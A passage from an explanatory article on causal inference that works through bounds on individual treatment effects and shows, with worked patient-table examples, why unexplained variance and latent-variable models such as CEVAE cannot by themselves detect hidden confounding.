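All three columns fit the trial results, and they would fit a larger trial with the same recovery rates just as well.

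The noise does limit how much the effect can vary among similar patients. The standard deviation of the effect can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the two outcomes, which here is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Squaring 0.8 gives the 0.64 in the right-hand column. If outcomes barely varied among similar patients, the effects couldn't vary much either. When outcomes are noisy, the effects could vary more, but the noise doesn't show that they do.

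Better covariates can narrow the range. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024) gives a rule for yes-or-no outcomes, which it credits to Kallus. The share harmed in a group of similar patients can be no larger than the smaller of the group's untreated recovery rate and its treated failure rate. In the whole table, both rates are 20 percent. Suppose the trial records the marker, and 20 percent of untreated patients recover whether or not they have it. Among patients with the marker, only 5 percent fail to recover when treated, so the drug can harm at most 5 percent of them. The limit for the others is still 20 percent, and the overall maximum falls from 20 percent to 12.5 percent.

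Covariates also give a lower bound on the variance of individual effects. With the marker, the average effect is 0.75 in one group and 0.45 in the other, so the variance of these averages is 0.0225. By the law of total variance, individual effects must vary at least that much. This bound adds nothing in the patient table, because an average effect of 0.6 on a yes-or-no outcome already requires a variance of at least 0.24. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) obtains the same kind of bound from records that follow the same people over several periods. Under a number of further assumptions, these records identify average effects for people who share an unmeasured characteristic.

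### Makarov bounds

Many outcomes are instead numbers, such as blood pressure or cost. For these, researchers use bounds that Makarov published in 1982 and that Fan and Park later applied to treatment effects. The bounds give lower and upper limits on the share of people whose effect is at or below some value δ. If higher outcomes are better, setting δ = 0 gives limits on the share who gain nothing or are worse off.

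Write F₁(y) for the share of people whose outcome with treatment would be at or below y, and F₀(y) for the same share without treatment. A randomised trial identifies both. Now pick any threshold y. Someone with Y¹ at or below y and Y⁰ above y − δ must have an effect below δ. A share F₁(y) meets the condition on Y¹, and at most F₀(y − δ) of the population fails the condition on Y⁰, so at least F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ) meets both. This holds for every threshold, so the best lower bound uses the threshold where the difference is largest:

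lower bound = max(0, max over y of [F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ)])

The same argument, applied to people whose effect must exceed δ, gives

upper bound = 1 + min(0, min over y of [F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ)])

Suppose a trial measures a health score that follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 in each arm. The mean is 0 without treatment and 2 with it. For δ = 0, the lower bound is 0. The upper bound comes from the threshold y = 1, where F₁ is 0.159 and F₀ is 0.841, which gives 1 + 0.159 − 0.841 = 0.32. So up to 32 percent of patients might gain nothing, even though the average gain is two standard deviations.

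If the treatment adds 2 points to everyone, every patient gains. If it reverses the order, so that whoever would do best untreated does worst treated, 16 percent fail to gain. The share who fail to gain reaches its maximum, 32 percent, under another pairing of outcomes, in which those patients score exactly the same with and without treatment. The full reversal gives the largest variance of effects, 4, so the worst pairing for the share who fail to gain is not the worst for the variance. The Makarov bounds are correct at each δ separately, but the curve they trace isn't a possible distribution of effects, and the largest and smallest variances have to be calculated separately.

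Bounds computed from real data can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some borrowers had to repay in monthly instalments, with fees for missed payments. This lowered the average cost of a loan by 183 pesos, from 942. On a percentage measure of cost, the Makarov bounds on the share of borrowers whose costs rose are 4 and 72 percent. These bounds are still useful because they imply that at least 28 percent of borrowers saved money, whereas only 11 percent chose the instalment plan when it was optional.

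The same study estimated average effects for borrowers with similar survey answers. Among people who would not have chosen the plan, only 1 percent of these averages were unfavourable. The study suggests that cost increases are therefore rare in this group, but this doesn't follow, because a favourable average can include people whose costs rise. In the patient table, the average effect is a very favourable 0.6, and the treatment could still harm a fifth of the patients.

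### Estimating the bounds for particular patients

Computing Makarov bounds for a patient with covariates x requires estimates of F₁ and F₀ for similar patients. The plug-in method trains a network to estimate each and puts the results into the formulas. Melnychuk and colleagues object that the network for treated outcomes learns mostly from the kinds of patients doctors tend to treat, and that any error in either network passes directly into the bounds. The bounds may also depend on fewer covariates than the outcomes do, and the plug-in method can't take advantage of this.

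Their alternative, the AU-learner, works in stages:

1. Set aside part of the data. On the rest, fit the propensity score and the two outcome distributions.
2. For each patient set aside, compute the plug-in bounds for a range of values of δ.
3. Correct each bound using that patient's actual outcome.
4. Repeat until every patient has had a turn, then train a new model to predict the corrected bounds from the covariates.

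The correction compares the observed outcome with the model's prediction. Suppose the lower bound for a treated patient depends on the threshold y = 1. The model's predicted probability of an outcome at or below 1 was 30 percent, and the patient's outcome was below 1. Since the event occurred, it counts as 1, and the difference is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Dividing this by the patient's propensity score of 0.25 gives a correction of 2.8. The division gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got.

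A correction of 2.8 is awkwardly large for a share that must lie between 0 and 1, so Melnychuk and colleagues multiply the corrections by 0.25 in one version of the method and by 0.01 in another. Their main theorem is that small errors in the fitted models have only a second-order effect on the result, so errors of around 10 percent might change it by only about 1 percent. But the theorem applies to the full correction, and the version they tested gives up some of that guarantee to be more stable on small data sets.

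The tests modestly support the AU-learner. On a benchmark built from handwritten digits, with 785 covariates per case, the error in the upper bound was 0.35 for the better version of the AU-learner, 0.40 for the plug-in method and 0.38 for a two-stage method without the correction. For the lower bound, the errors were 0.36, 0.39 and 0.39. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.16. On small data sets, the simpler methods sometimes did as well or better, and Melnychuk and colleagues recommend the AU-learner mainly for how it behaves as the amount of data grows.

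Better estimation makes the bounds more accurate but does not close the gap between them. For one child in the IHDP benchmark, where the true outcome distributions are known, the average effect of the home visits is 2.34, but the probability that the visits bring no benefit could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.24.

Some Bayesian methods report a single distribution of individual effects. Melnychuk and colleagues point out that this requires an extra assumption about how the noise enters the outcomes. Researchers can easily make such an assumption without noticing. For example, drawing a treated and an untreated outcome separately from a network's two heads and subtracting one from the other treats Y¹ and Y⁰ as independent. For the patient table, this would give a variance of 0.32 (the middle column), which the trial did not show.

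### A single number for the variance

Xu and Mazaheri (2026), in *Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect*, adopt a version of this assumption openly and derive the variance of individual effects from it. Their abstract says that observed data identify this variance under mild assumptions, "even in the presence of unobserved confounders". Read on its own, that sounds like a way round both hidden confounding and the missing second outcome. The theorems are narrower. Besides the usual link between recorded and potential outcomes, they assume two things:

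- There is no hidden confounding, given the covariates X.
- Given X, the two potential outcomes are uncorrelated, so that E[Y¹Y⁰ | X] = E[Y¹ | X] E[Y⁰ | X].

The formula uses the mean and variance of the outcome at each value of X, so the covariates in these conditions have to be in the data. The method can therefore handle only measured confounders, not an unrecorded variable like sturdiness that guides the doctors' choices. It is still an advance on the earlier work by Kawakami and Tian, which, according to Xu and Mazaheri, allowed for no confounders at all.

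Under these assumptions the variance of individual effects is

Var[Y¹ − Y⁰] = Var[CATE(X)] + E[Var(Y | T = 1, X) + Var(Y | T = 0, X)]

The patients in the table all have the same covariates, so the CATE doesn't vary and the variance of the effects is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Xu and Mazaheri prove that this variance isn't unique without assuming zero correlation between Y¹ and Y⁰. In their counterexample, outcomes in both arms follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 1. The same data are consistent with Y¹ = Y⁰ for everyone, which gives the effects a variance of 0, and with Y¹ = −Y⁰, which gives them a variance of 4.

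Zero correlation is a much stronger condition than "mild" suggests. It rules out a treatment that has the same effect on everyone, unless the covariates predict outcomes perfectly. If a drug adds 2 points to every patient's health score, the variance of its effect is 0, but with a noise variance of 1 in each arm the formula gives 2. Zero correlation also rules out most unmeasured traits that help patients with or without treatment. Suppose the marker raises the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.3 in untreated patients and from 0.65 to 0.95 in treated patients. The covariance of the two outcomes is then 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. If nothing else links them, the true variance is 0.32 − 2 × 0.015 = 0.29. The formula also gives 0.29 if the marker is recorded, but it gives 0.32 if the marker isn't.

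Xu and Mazaheri defend the assumption with the example of a vaccine. If the covariates include every relevant risk factor, they would not expect the vaccine's effectiveness to be correlated with unvaccinated outcomes. Taken literally, this example undermines the assumption. A person's vaccinated outcome, Y¹, is their unvaccinated outcome, Y⁰, plus the vaccine's effect. If that effect is unrelated to Y⁰, then Y¹ and Y⁰ are positively correlated, unless Y⁰ doesn't vary among people with the same covariates.

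Their simulations can't settle the question, because the main one already makes the assumption. In it, the treatment effect depends on a covariate with variance 1, and the outcome has noise with variance 1. With 5,000 cases, their estimator was off by 0.15 on average, while the variance of CATEs estimated by a causal forest (an ensemble of decision trees) was off by 2.13. Errors of that size imply that each potential outcome had its own draw of noise, which makes the true variance of individual treatment effects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If each simulated person had kept the same noise under both treatments, the data would have looked identical, but the true variance would have been 1. The causal forest would then have been nearly right, and the new estimator would have been off by about 2.

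According to an appendix to the paper, anyone who drops the zero-correlation assumption must either assume a value for the missing covariance or settle for bounds. Both options still require correct outcome distributions for the two treatments. If the doctors in the table tended to give one of the treatments to sturdier patients, 0.8 and 0.2 are the recovery rates of two different kinds of patient, so even the range from 0.24 to 0.64 may not contain the true variance.

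## Why can unexplained variance not reveal a hidden confounder?

Unexplained variance can't reveal a hidden confounder because a world with one and a world without one can produce the same records. The variance depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds. For example, at least three worlds could have produced the patient table, and in one of them the treatment has no effect.

### Three worlds behind one table

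In world A, recovery depends partly on chance. Doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the treatment. Treated patients have an 80 percent chance of recovery and untreated patients a 20 percent chance, and no other fact about a patient would improve the prediction. With 500 patients in each row, we expect 400 recoveries with treatment and 100 without, so the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.6.

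In world B, sturdiness (U) determines who recovers. Half of the 1,000 patients are sturdy, and with or without treatment, all of them recover and none of the others do. Doctors notice sturdiness but don't record it, and they treat 80 percent of the sturdy patients and only 20 percent of the rest. The treated row therefore contains 400 sturdy patients, who recover, and 100 others, who don't. The untreated row contains the remaining 100 sturdy patients and 400 others. This is the same table, but the treatment effect is 0 for every patient.

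In world C, a hidden trait again decides who recovers, but it does not affect who gets the treatment. The trait is the patient's response type, an idea Greenland and Robins used in 1986 for exposures that may cause disease. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* recounts that they called people "doomed" if they would fall ill with or without the exposure and "immune" if they would stay healthy either way, and that the exposure could cause or prevent disease in everyone else. Suppose, as in the earlier case where the treatment harms nobody, that 200 patients would recover either way, 200 would not recover either way, and 600 would recover only with treatment. Doctors toss a coin, so half of each type gets the treatment. The treated row then has 100 + 300 = 400 recoveries and the untreated row has 100, so the average effect is 0.6.

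| | World A | World B | World C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What decides recovery | Treatment and chance | Sturdiness | Treatment and response type |
| Who gets the treatment | Coin toss | Mostly sturdy patients | Coin toss |
| Recovery rates in the records | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Unexplained variance in each row | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Recovery rate with treatment for everyone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
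| Recovery rate with treatment for no one | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True effect | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A hospital that gives the treatment to its next 1,000 patients can expect 800 recoveries in worlds A and C. In world B it can expect 500, the same number as if it had treated nobody.

Worlds A and C match two versions of the potential-outcome model. In the usual version, each person has a definite Y¹ and Y⁰ before treatment, as in world C. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, note that the model also works if probabilities replace these definite outcomes, as in world A. The difference matters for future research because in world C a test for response type could pick out the 600 patients who need the treatment, while no such test could exist in world A.

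### Why no calculation can tell them apart

All the patients have the same covariates, so four shares describe the whole distribution of the records: 0.4 treated and recovered, 0.1 treated and not recovered, 0.1 untreated and recovered, and 0.4 untreated and not recovered. These shares are the same in all three worlds, so anything computed from them is also the same, including the variance of 0.16, the entropy version of aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between plausible outcome functions.

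The argument also holds for finite samples. Any given set of records is equally likely in every world, so a statistical test for confounding would come out positive equally often in all of them. If the test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time in world A, it detects the confounder in world B only 5 percent of the time.

Jesson and colleagues point out that hidden confounding also leaves unexplained variation in who gets treated. The propensity score in the table is 0.5, so the variance of the treatment is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in every world. In world B, sturdiness accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of this, because the treatment rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 from the average. In worlds A and C, all 0.25 comes from coin tosses. A large unexplained variance in treatment is not in itself a warning sign, since a randomised trial creates it on purpose. If the covariates explained the treatment completely,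 there would be no overlap.

The covariance of treatment and outcome can't reveal a hidden confounder either, because it is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 in all three worlds. In worlds A and C, this is the effect times the variance of the treatment, 0.6 × 0.25. In world B, it arises entirely because sturdy patients are more likely both to get the treatment and to recover.

Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, split an observed difference into a true effect and a bias. Let q be the share of treated patients who would have recovered without treatment. For the table, the split is

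0.8 − 0.2 = (0.8 − q) + (q − 0.2)

Here 0.8 − q is the effect on the treated patients, and q − 0.2 is the bias from comparing them with a different group. In worlds A and C, q is 0.2, so there is no bias. In world B, q is 0.8, so the whole difference is bias. Nobody can observe q, because the treated patients did not go without treatment. Greenland and colleagues note that the data can't identify the effect without identifying the bias.

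For the same reason, Jesson and colleagues say that without further assumptions, we generally can't tell how much of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from confounding.

### Two unknowns in the 0.16

We don't know how much of the 0.16 variance comes from hidden variables rather than chance, or how strongly those variables influence treatment. Hidden variables account for none of the variance in world A and all of it in worlds B and C, yet B and C have different treatment effects. Knowing how much of the variance comes from hidden variables would therefore not tell us the effect.

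A simple formula shows why. Suppose U raises the chance of recovery by δ, with or without treatment. Let p₁ be the share of treated patients who have U, and p₀ the share of untreated patients who do. Then

variance due to U within a row = δ² p(1 − p)

bias in the estimated effect = δ(p₁ − p₀)

where p is the share in that row. The variance depends on how mixed the patients are within a row, whereas the bias depends on how much the two rows differ. In world B, δ is 1 and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.16 and a bias of 0.6.

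Less extreme worlds can also produce the patient table. In each column below, a hidden trait accounts for a quarter of the unexplained variance and chance for the rest.

| | Trait influences treatment | Trait doesn't influence treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of treated patients with the trait | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of untreated patients with the trait | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Treated recovery rate, with and without the trait | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.6 |
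| Untreated recovery rate, with and without the trait | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Variance due to the trait in each row | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| True effect | 0.3 | 0.6 |

So even if the hospital knew that a hidden trait explained exactly 0.04 of the 0.16 unexplained variance, the true effect could be either 0.6 or 0.3.

### Confounding with no unexplained variance

Low unexplained variance doesn't rule out a hidden confounder either. Suppose doctors treat every sturdy patient and nobody else, and sturdiness alone determines who recovers. All 500 treated patients recover, and none of the 500 untreated patients do. The unexplained variance is zero and the apparent effect is 1, but the true effect is 0. Overlap looks ideal, because the propensity score given the recorded covariates is 0.5. The same records could have come from a perfect cure assigned by coin toss.

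World B lies partway towards this extreme. In the table below, the treatment never does anything, so the apparent effect is pure bias.

| Share of sturdy patients who get the treatment | Share of others who get it | Apparent effect | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bias grows as the unexplained variance shrinks, because treatment becomes a better proxy for sturdiness. In world B, the outcome has a total variance of 0.25 across all 1,000 patients. A model given only the treatment leaves 0.16 unexplained and attributes the other 0.09 to the treatment. The error is in the 0.09 that looks explained, so examining the unexplained 0.16 cannot reveal the confounder.

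*Bayesian Structural Causal Inference*, part of the documentation for the Python library CausalPy, shows the same pattern in a simulation with numerical treatments and outcomes. The simulation generates 2,500 cases in which each unit of treatment raises the outcome by 3. Hidden influences add a variance of 9 to both the treatment and the outcome, and the correlation ρ between these influences sets the strength of the hidden confounding. The estimates below come from an ordinary regression that includes all the measured covariates. The unexplained variance, calculated from the simulation's settings, is 9(1 − ρ²).

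| Correlation ρ | Estimated effect (true value 3) | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 3.12 | 8.9 |
| 0.56 | 3.54 | 6.2 |
| 0.78 | 3.78 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 |

You can't work back from a variance of 6.2 to a correlation of 0.56 unless you already know that the hidden influence on the outcome has a variance of 9. Unless you also know which covariates affect only the treatment, you can't use the data to distinguish this case from one with no hidden confounding, a true effect of about 3.6 and a noise variance of 6.2. The errors can be much larger than in this table. With a yes-or-no treatment and the same true effect of 3, the estimates ranged from −1.2 to 7.2 as ρ went from −1 to 1.

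### Agreement on the wrong answer

Epistemic uncertainty doesn't reveal the confounder in world B either. The estimated effect of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.025, so plausible outcome functions already agree closely. With a hundred times as many patients, the standard error falls to 0.0025. The functions converge on the truth in worlds A and C, but in world B they converge just as fast on the same 0.6, even though the true effect is 0. The gap between the estimate and the true effect in world B therefore grows from 24 standard errors to about 240.

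*Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding* (2017) contrasts three sources of uncertainty. Sampling variation shrinks as the sample grows, and larger samples can in principle make the bias from a misspecified model arbitrarily small. Bias from unmeasured confounders remains no matter how large the sample is. Gutman and colleagues likewise separate statistical uncertainty from the causal uncertainty that comes with unverifiable assumptions.

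A Bayesian could assign probabilities to the worlds themselves. Suppose she gives world B a prior probability of 0.3 and worlds A and C a combined 0.7. Since every world makes the records equally probable, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and her posterior probability for world B is still 0.3 after a million patients. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the influence of an ordinary prior on a statistical parameter tends to fade as data accumulate, but conclusions stay sensitive to causal assumptions however large the sample.

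Her uncertainty about the effect is also much larger than the outcome model's standard error of 0.025. Across the worlds, the effect has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.076, so its standard deviation is 0.27, about eleven times the standard error.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) calls this extra component "delphic" uncertainty. The paper studies programs that learn from records of past decisions, and gives an example of two worlds with identical data but different best actions. Its version of the law of total variance has three terms. Two are the aleatoric and epistemic parts, averaged over the worlds compatible with the data. The third is the delphic part, the variance between those worlds, which remains even with infinite data and no noise.

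Naming this component separately makes it clear that disagreement between outcome functions doesn't include it. But its size depends on which worlds you include and how you weight them. If the Bayesian had given world B a probability of 0.05, the standard deviation would have been 0.13, and she could not have told from the records which of the two priors was better.

### Why confounding is a causal notion

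Pearl explains the problem by distinguishing associational concepts from causal ones. You can define an associational concept, such as a correlation, a regression or a propensity score, from the joint distribution of the measured variables. Effects and confounding are causal concepts, because they concern what would happen if something changed. The patient table describes recoveries under the doctors' current habits. Nothing in probability theory determines how the table would look if the doctors started treating everyone.

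Researchers have often tried to define confounders statistically, roughly as variables associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl objects that a variable on the path from treatment to outcome also fits this definition. For example, if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure after treatment is associated with both the drug and strokes. It isn't a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Pearl concludes that confounding bias "cannot be detected or corrected by statistical methods alone".

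A common informal check is to adjust for another covariate and see whether the estimate changes. Greenland and Robins warn that a change doesn't show that confounding has decreased, because adjustment can also introduce confounding. Some measures, such as odds ratios, can change after adjustment even when there was no confounding.

Some tests for hidden confounding work under extra conditions. *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (Pearl, 2013) describes tests that can warn of bias, or of an absence of bias that depends on a coincidence. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (2022) proposes a test for data from several environments. Neither approach uses the size of the unexplained variance in a single table.

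### The general theorem

The three worlds are an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2022) considers structural causal models, in which hidden background variables have probabilities and each measured variable is determined by its own function. The paper proves that for every such model, another has the same observed distribution but different effects of interventions. The proof assumes finitely many measured variables, each with finitely many possible values.

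However the measured variables are related, the rival model can have a single hidden variable, U, that determines all of them. For example, U can be a complete patient record, drawn with the same frequencies as the real records, with the treatment and the outcome taking their values from it. For the patient table, U would have four possible values, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The resulting records match the real ones exactly, even though the treatment has no effect on the outcome in this model.

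If treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, a rival model can instead include a hidden benefit. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example where half the treated and half the untreated patients recover. The treatment may have no effect, or there may be a quarter of all patients who would recover only with treatment and whom doctors never treat. In that second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent.

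Confounding can even make a harmful drug look good. In another of their examples, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. Doctors give it mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Survival would be 25 percent if everyone took the drug and 40 percent if no one did. A hospital that didn't record the symptom could easily conclude that the drug saves lives.

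The theorem still applies to more powerful neural networks. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) builds structural causal models out of neural networks and proves that these can represent any structural causal model with discrete variables. Training one to match the observed distribution still doesn't ensure that it predicts interventions correctly, because other networks match the same distribution and predict different effects. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts from this problem and measures how far one must go beyond the observed data to resolve such disagreements.

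The theorem applies when you have only the observed distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, since assumptions about the causal structure can rule out some of the rival models.

### Do several peaks give a confounder away?

A numerical outcome carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but it does not necessarily reveal a hidden confounder. Suppose the hospital records a health score instead. Patients who do well score around 10 and the others around 0, with a variance of 1 around each value. A histogram of the treated patients has a large peak at 10, containing 80 percent of them, and a small one at 0. For untreated patients the proportions are reversed. These histograms could arise because there are two kinds of patient and doctors prefer to treat one kind, but they are not enough to establish that.

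That is what happens in world B, where sturdy patients score around 10 whether or not they are treated. But world C gives the same histograms if the treatment moves 60 percent of patients from the lower peak to the upper one, and so does world A if each patient's response is random. Treated patients average 8 and untreated patients average 2 in all three worlds, but the true effect is 0 in world B and 6 in the other two. A mixture density network could learn the full shape of both histograms, but it would learn the same shapes in every world.

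A single peak in the outcomes doesn't rule out a confounder either. The hidden influences in the CausalPy simulation follow bell curves, so the outcomes among cases with the same covariates and treatment form a single bell curve however strong the confounding is.

Peaks can be informative if you know what causes them. Suppose a blood measurement has two peaks because people inherit one of two versions of an enzyme. Treatment can't change which version a person has, so if the proportions of the two versions differ between large groups of treated and untreated patients, something must have linked the enzyme to who got treated. But the hospital would have to know from biology that treatment can't move patients between the peaks, because it could not have learned this from the histograms.

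## Can a model that includes the hidden confounder recover it?

A model can recover a hidden confounder's influence only if the records contain traces of the confounder and the model's assumptions about those traces are right. The patient table contains none. A network that includes sturdiness as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody measured, can fit the table perfectly, but the treatment effect could still be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8.

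### Equal likelihoods

A latent-variable model assigns probabilities to U, to treatment given U, and to recovery given both, then averages over U to get the probability of what the hospital recorded. World A, where the treatment works, and world B, where sturdiness accounts for the whole difference in recovery, are two parameter settings of such a model. Both give the records the same probability, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many patients there are.

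In practice a network learns its parameters instead of choosing between two fixed worlds, but this doesn't help. Let q again be the share of treated patients who would have recovered without treatment, and let r be the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with it. The average effect is then

0.5 × (0.8 − q) + 0.5 × (r − 0.2) = 0.3 + (r − q)/2

The records determine every number here except q and r. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) describes the general case by splitting the parameters into φ, which determines the distribution of the data, and λ, which doesn't. The data can determine φ completely, but the posterior for λ given φ equals the prior for λ given φ, whatever the data. In the table, φ is the four shares and λ is the pair (q, r).

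Suppose a Bayesian considers every value of q and r between 0 and 1 equally plausible. With unlimited data, her posterior for the effect has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and it gives the true effects in worlds A and B (0.6 and 0) the same density. A colleague spreads his belief evenly over values of q within 0.1 of the untreated recovery rate and values of r within 0.1 of the treated one. His posterior has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Both posteriors fit the records equally well. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a general version of this result, in which the data determine the identified set and the prior determines the distribution within it.

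A neural network with a latent confounder has no explicit prior on q and r, but its priors on the weights and on U imply one, which its designer may never have looked at.

### Evidence that comes from the prior

Comparing models with and without a hidden confounder can produce what looks like evidence for one of them. Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 52 positive results, 699 negative and 36 missing. One model assumes that results are missing at random, and the other allows people with missing results to differ from the rest. No data of this kind can test that assumption, yet with conventional flat priors, the Bayes factor (the ratio by which the data change the odds between two models) is 3.73 in favour of missing at random. With half the results missing, the same priors would give a factor of about 0.67, which favours the other model.

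This happens because the two models' priors imply different distributions for φ. As the sample grows, the Bayes factor approaches the ratio of the two prior densities at the true φ. If the data could distinguish the models, it would instead go to zero or infinity.

The same thing can happen with hidden confounding. Suppose that in one model the treatment may affect recovery and there is no hidden confounder, with flat priors on the treatment rate and the two recovery rates. In the other, sturdiness alone determines recovery, with flat priors on the share of sturdy patients and on the treatment rates of sturdy and other patients. For the patient table, the Bayes factor is exactly 1. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had recovered, it would be about 2.8 in favour of the hidden confounder, however those 100 recoveries were divided between treated and untreated patients. A Bayes factor of 2.8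 can't be evidence of confounding here, because it would be the same if treatment and recovery were unrelated.

Data can partly test some assumptions that look untestable, because φ can limit the possible values of λ. In another of Gustafson's examples, researchers compare two groups on an outcome that the records may misstate, and they ask whether the records are perfect. If they start from even odds and assume the records are at least 85 percent accurate for each true outcome, the probability that the records are perfect can never fall below 0.416, but it can rise close to 1. It rises that far when a recorded rate is very near 0 or 1, because error-prone records would seldom produce such a rate. The four shares in the patient table, however, are compatible with every q and r between 0 and 1, so they cannot test assumptions about q and r in this way.

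### A latent input for the outcome alone

Depeweg and colleagues feed their network an extra random input that might look like a hidden confounder. This input, z, is a number drawn for each case from a Gaussian with mean 0, and it stands in for unobserved features that affect the output. If the treatment is one of the network's ordinary inputs, z can represent sturdiness as a cause of recovery.

But the model draws z independently of the inputs, so z has the same distribution among treated and untreated patients, which rules out world B. When fitted to the table, such a network could attribute all of the 0.16 to z, for example by letting treated patients recover whenever z is in the lowest 80 percent of its range and untreated patients whenever it is in the lowest 20 percent. Its estimated effect would still be 0.6. To represent world B, the model also needs a link from the latent variable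 to the treatment. With that link, an effect of 0 is possible but no more probable than 0.6.

A latent input z causes difficulties even when nobody is estimating a treatment effect. Doubling z and halving its weights leaves the predictions unchanged, and other trade-offs between z and the weights are possible. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference for how uncertainty should split into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Networks trained by ordinary variational inference reconstructed the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately. The paper's own training method came closer to the reference.

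### Proxies for the confounder

A latent confounder is much easier to study if the hospital has recorded proxies, which are noisy signs of it. Suppose the hospital in world B gives every patient a grip test before treatment. Sturdy patients pass 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. Once sturdiness is accounted for, the result is unrelated to treatment or recovery.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | Difference |
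| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the test | 360 of 370 | 90 of 130 | 0.28 |
| Failed the test | 40 of 130 | 10 of 370 | 0.28 |

Treating the test result as an ordinary covariate reduces the estimated effect from 0.6 to 0.28, but the true effect is 0. Someone who knows the test's error rates can recover the true effect. Among treated patients who recovered, 360 of 400 passed the test, which is the 90 percent expected if all of them were sturdy. Among treated patients who didn't recover, 10 of 100 passed, which is the 10 percent expected if none of them were sturdy. The pass rates are the same for untreated patients. Sturdiness therefore accounts for every recovery, and the treatment effect is 0.

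The answer depends on an assumption about what the test measures. If doctors had based their decisions on the test result itself, and nothing else was hidden, the records would be identical but 0.28 would be correct.

Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, tried to extend this approach to large sets of proxies with unknown error rates. Their example of a confounder is socio-economic status, with postcode and type of job as proxies. Earlier methods guaranteed the right answer only under strong assumptions, such as a confounder with a known number of categories. Their causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) replaces these with neural networks:

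1. An encoder network takes a patient's proxies x, treatment t and outcome y, and outputs a distribution q(z | x, t, y) over the latent confounder z.
2. Decoder networks predict the proxies from z, the treatment from z, and the outcome from z and t.
3. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound rewards accurate decoding and penalises q for straying from the prior, a standard Gaussian.
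4. To estimate the effect, one sets t to 1 and then to 0, averages the predicted outcome over z each time, and subtracts.

The supporting theorem shows that CEVAE estimates the causal effect correctly if it recovers the joint distribution of the confounder, proxies, treatment and outcome. The theorem is correct, but it assumes this recovery, which is the hard part. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory on when such networks recover the true model.

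Louizos and colleagues' main experiment used records of 11,984 pairs of same-sex American twins who both weighed under 2 kilograms at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, and the outcome was death within a year, which happened to 16.4 percent of the heavier twins and 18.9 percent of the lighter ones. Since the records contain both twins, the true effect is known. They created confounding by hiding one twin of each pair, with a probability that depended on the length of the pregnancy. They then replaced that length with three noisy copies. With little noise, CEVAE did slightly worse than methods that adjusted for the copies directly, but its error grew much less as the noise increased.

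CEVAE even had a low error when the copies were pure noise. Other covariates, such as a cervical condition that causes early birth, may have served as proxies. The result is still odd for a method that depends on proxies, and a low error on one data set doesn't show that the estimate would approach the truth with more data.

### When the latent variable goes wrong

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether a model that includes the hidden confounder can recover it. They mostly used data from which the right answer can in theory be recovered, so a failure would be due to the method.

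CEVAE did well when all variables were Gaussian and all relationships were linear. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that a linear version with a one-dimensional latent variable gives the correct causal effect, given unlimited data and perfect training. The full neural version also seemed to converge to the correct effect.

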